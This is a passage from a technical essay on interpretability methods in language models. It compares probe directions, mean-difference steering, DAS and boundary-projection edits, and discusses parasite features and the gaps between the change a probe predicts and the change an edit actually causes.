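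In this toy model, the unregularised probe had a lower probe loss than the ridge probe (0.000095 against 0.0040) but a much higher intervention loss (0.214 against 0.00195). DAS had an intervention loss of 0.00188. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. Emneby and colleagues don't say why this direction covaries with the target. With a variance that small, I suspect rounding error, though any tiny but systematic correlation would be enough to produce it. On held-out sequences, the unregularised probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe, but intervening with it had almost no effect on the model's output.

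These results concern regression probes, and the tests were swaps in Llama and steering in the toy model, not boundary projection. The steering test is similar to projection, though, because it applied the smallest edit that gives the probe a chosen prediction. Logistic probes, the usual kind in this literature, don't have the same formula for their weights, and Emneby and colleagues leave them for later work. They also chose each penalty strength λ by its intervention loss, whereas RAPTOR chooses its penalty by validation accuracy. The toy model suggests that RAPTOR's approach could select a probe whose direction has no effect on the model's output. Too strong a penalty is also harmful, since the intervention loss in Llama rose again beyond the best λ.

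### Reading a concept and writing it

A probe can weight a direction that the concept doesn't affect because of chance covariance, but also because the direction helps cancel noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One electrode picks up a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal, so the best decoder has weights (1, −1). The second electrode gets as much weight as the first, although it carries no brain signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

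Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, which extracts the signal from the data. An activation pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. For the two electrodes, the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives its pattern, up to scale. For two classes with the same covariance, the best linear filter is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ, as in the derivation of LEACE, so its pattern is the mean difference δ.

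An edit perpendicular to the probe's boundary moves a state along the filter. In another of their examples, two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Because the noise is correlated, the best filter points along (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second coordinate, which has no class information. If these points are hidden states, boundary projection moves (1.5, 0) to (1.2, −0.6). If the later network uses only the first coordinate, the state keeps 80% of its margin, and t* is 5.

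An experimenter can reach the same boundary by moving along the mean difference instead:

h′ = h − (w·h + b) δ/(w·δ).

LEACE also moves states along δ, though the plane it moves them onto need not be the probe's boundary. The edit above moves (1.5, 0) to (0, 0), which lies on the decision boundary of a network that reads only the first coordinate and also on that of a network that uses the filter (1, 2). The edit is longer than the minimal-norm edit, 1.5 instead of 0.67, but it works for both networks.

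This works because, as EleutherAI proved, a step along −δ lowers the "plural" score of every linear predictor that beats a constant guess. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this to prove that when the model's linear readout is unknown, the mean difference is the direction with the largest worst-case effect. That makes it a good direction to try first. However, the effect is guaranteed only to be positive and may still be small, and δ also contains anything else that differs between the two sets of sentences, such as their average length.

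### A comparison at equal side effects

An edit can look effective simply because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions only at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. Their directions have the form

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

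Σ_W is the average covariance within a class, and λ is measured in units of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class. Small values of λ give approximately the best filter, and large values give the mean difference. Ridge regression on class labels produces the same family, so the comparison also applies to regularisation.

In tests of truthfulness and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, the best probes were near λ = τ for all six pairs of model and concept, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, at 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes were.

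How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe direction did about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage seems to come from a mismatch between the texts that defined the directions and the prompts used for steering. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

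This is the most carefully controlled evidence for mean-difference edits, but it doesn't test boundary projection. The size of each edit is proportional to the length of the state rather than its distance from a boundary, and Sadeghi and Becker computed their filters from a formula instead of training probes. An equal side effect on Wikipedia sentences also doesn't ensure equal disruption of the task.

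The mean difference doesn't always steer better than a probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses between conflicting instructions, for example about whether to answer in JSON. The mean difference separated the hidden states best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and produced refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic probes, one per conflict, scored 0.395, although the probes scored only 0.11 to 0.26 individually. Averaging may have cancelled out what was specific to each conflict. Here too, the direction that separated the classes best was a poor choice for an edit, but in this case that direction was the mean difference.

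### Splitting the gap between predicted and actual change

How wrong is a prediction based on a probe? Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an exact answer for small edits. Let F(h) be a model output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let Δ(h) be the edit. The average first-order effect of the edit, which they call its attribution, is

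α = E[Δ(h)·∇F(h)],

where E is the average over prompts. For boundary projection with a linear margin, this is the average of −s(u·ŵ). The probe in their analysis is a least-squares fit to the output F itself, so it should have an advantage over a probe fitted to concept labels. Multiplying its slope by the average edit gives the probe-implied change ρ. They prove that

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

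The Stein residual arises because a regression slope reflects differences between prompts, while a gradient measures change near one prompt. It is zero if F is linear or the states are Gaussian.

The omitted-variable term covers information that the probe picks up through correlation but the edit leaves in place. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value, the network reads only the second, and both the probe and the edit use only the first. The probe then implies a change of 1 for each unit of the edit, but the actual change is 0. The two coordinates could belong to different positions in a sentence, as may happen when grammatical number has already spread from the subject to other words and an experimenter edits only the subject's hidden state.

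The edit–gradient covariance is nonzero when the edit's size and the network's sensitivity vary together. It can matter for boundary projection, which moves each state by its own distance, but it is zero for steering with a fixed vector.

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using directions from sparse autoencoders. For directions chosen by a standard importance test, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's slope. When they deleted single features, gradients predicted the sign of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probe figures are low partly because the probe read only the last token, so it predicted zero for features active only earlier in the prompt, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong.

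Adding more natural prompts wouldn't necessarily show how a model responds to an edit. If natural states never vary along some direction, two networks can agree on every natural state and still respond differently to a push along that direction, so no statistic computed from those states and outputs can determine the push's effect. In one set of steering experiments, almost all of each edit lay outside the space spanned by the observed states. But each comparison used at most 11 prompts, whose states span no more than 10 dimensions, so this result is weak evidence about how much states vary over a whole language.

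A probe can correctly predict the effect of a large edit even when the gradient does not. With the earlier plateau-shaped margin, 10·tanh(z/4), and states at probe logits of −20 and 20, the regression slope correctly predicts that moving a plural state to the boundary lowers the margin by 10. The Stein residual is large here because of the gradient's error, not the probe's. In the experiments, gradients usually predicted the effect of a push as large as a feature's maximum natural activation, but they failed for most features at five times that size. The distance to the boundary could be within the range where gradients usually work or beyond it, so an experimenter still has to run the edit.

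### Edits that succeed through the wrong pathway

An edit that changes the answer can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender to a language model, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Another direction in the same layer controls the verb's number, and positive values produce plural verbs. Suppose its value is −0.5 for every subject in the test, all of which are singular.

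The states are then (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". Copying the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from "woman" to "man" changes the state for "man" to (0, 0.5), so the model writes "the man are". The edit uses a difference in the first coordinate, which the model doesn't use, to change the second, which it does. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. By the usual standard for such experiments, the result would show that the model has a feature that turns gender into verb number.

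They proved that an invertible linear map can build one whenever some direction separates the inputs cleanly enough, another controls the output, and the two aren't parallel. They then found such features by training edits on their outcomes. In Pythia-1B, the trained edit made verb number follow the gender of singular subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the step in two-digit addition that carries a one to the tens. Their edit changed the tens digit as if it controlled the carry, but deleting the two dimensions it used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. The small drop is strong evidence, though not proof, that addition doesn't depend on these dimensions.

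Systematically varying the states along the two dimensions gave a clearer diagnosis. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the natural states was orthogonal to the one that changed the output, and the natural states of both classes lay in a region where the output was constant. With an edit trained on genuine subject–verb agreement, singular and plural states lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, respectively.

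This also complicates using DAS as a reference, because a search like DAS can find parasite features. Sutter and colleagues mostly needed maps slightly more flexible than standard DAS's rotations to find them, but they prove that rotations can also do so under stricter conditions. The birth-year result is more reassuring than a DAS result alone would be, because Emneby and colleagues fitted the ridge probes without outcome data, and one probe still came within about 26° of the DAS direction.

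Probe-based flips face a milder form of the problem. Sutter and colleagues only speculate about probes, which are not trained to change the output. But the overlap can arise by accident, and a strong edit magnifies its effect. Suppose that, in the example above, a slight correlation between gender and number in the training data gives a bias-free gender probe the weight vector (1, 0.2). For "man", boundary projection raises the number coordinate from −0.5 to −0.29, and reflection raises it to −0.08, so the verb remains singular in both cases. At t = 5, the step factor Hao and Linzen used for their largest effect, the coordinate reaches 0.56 and the verb becomes plural, although this network never uses gender to choose a verb.
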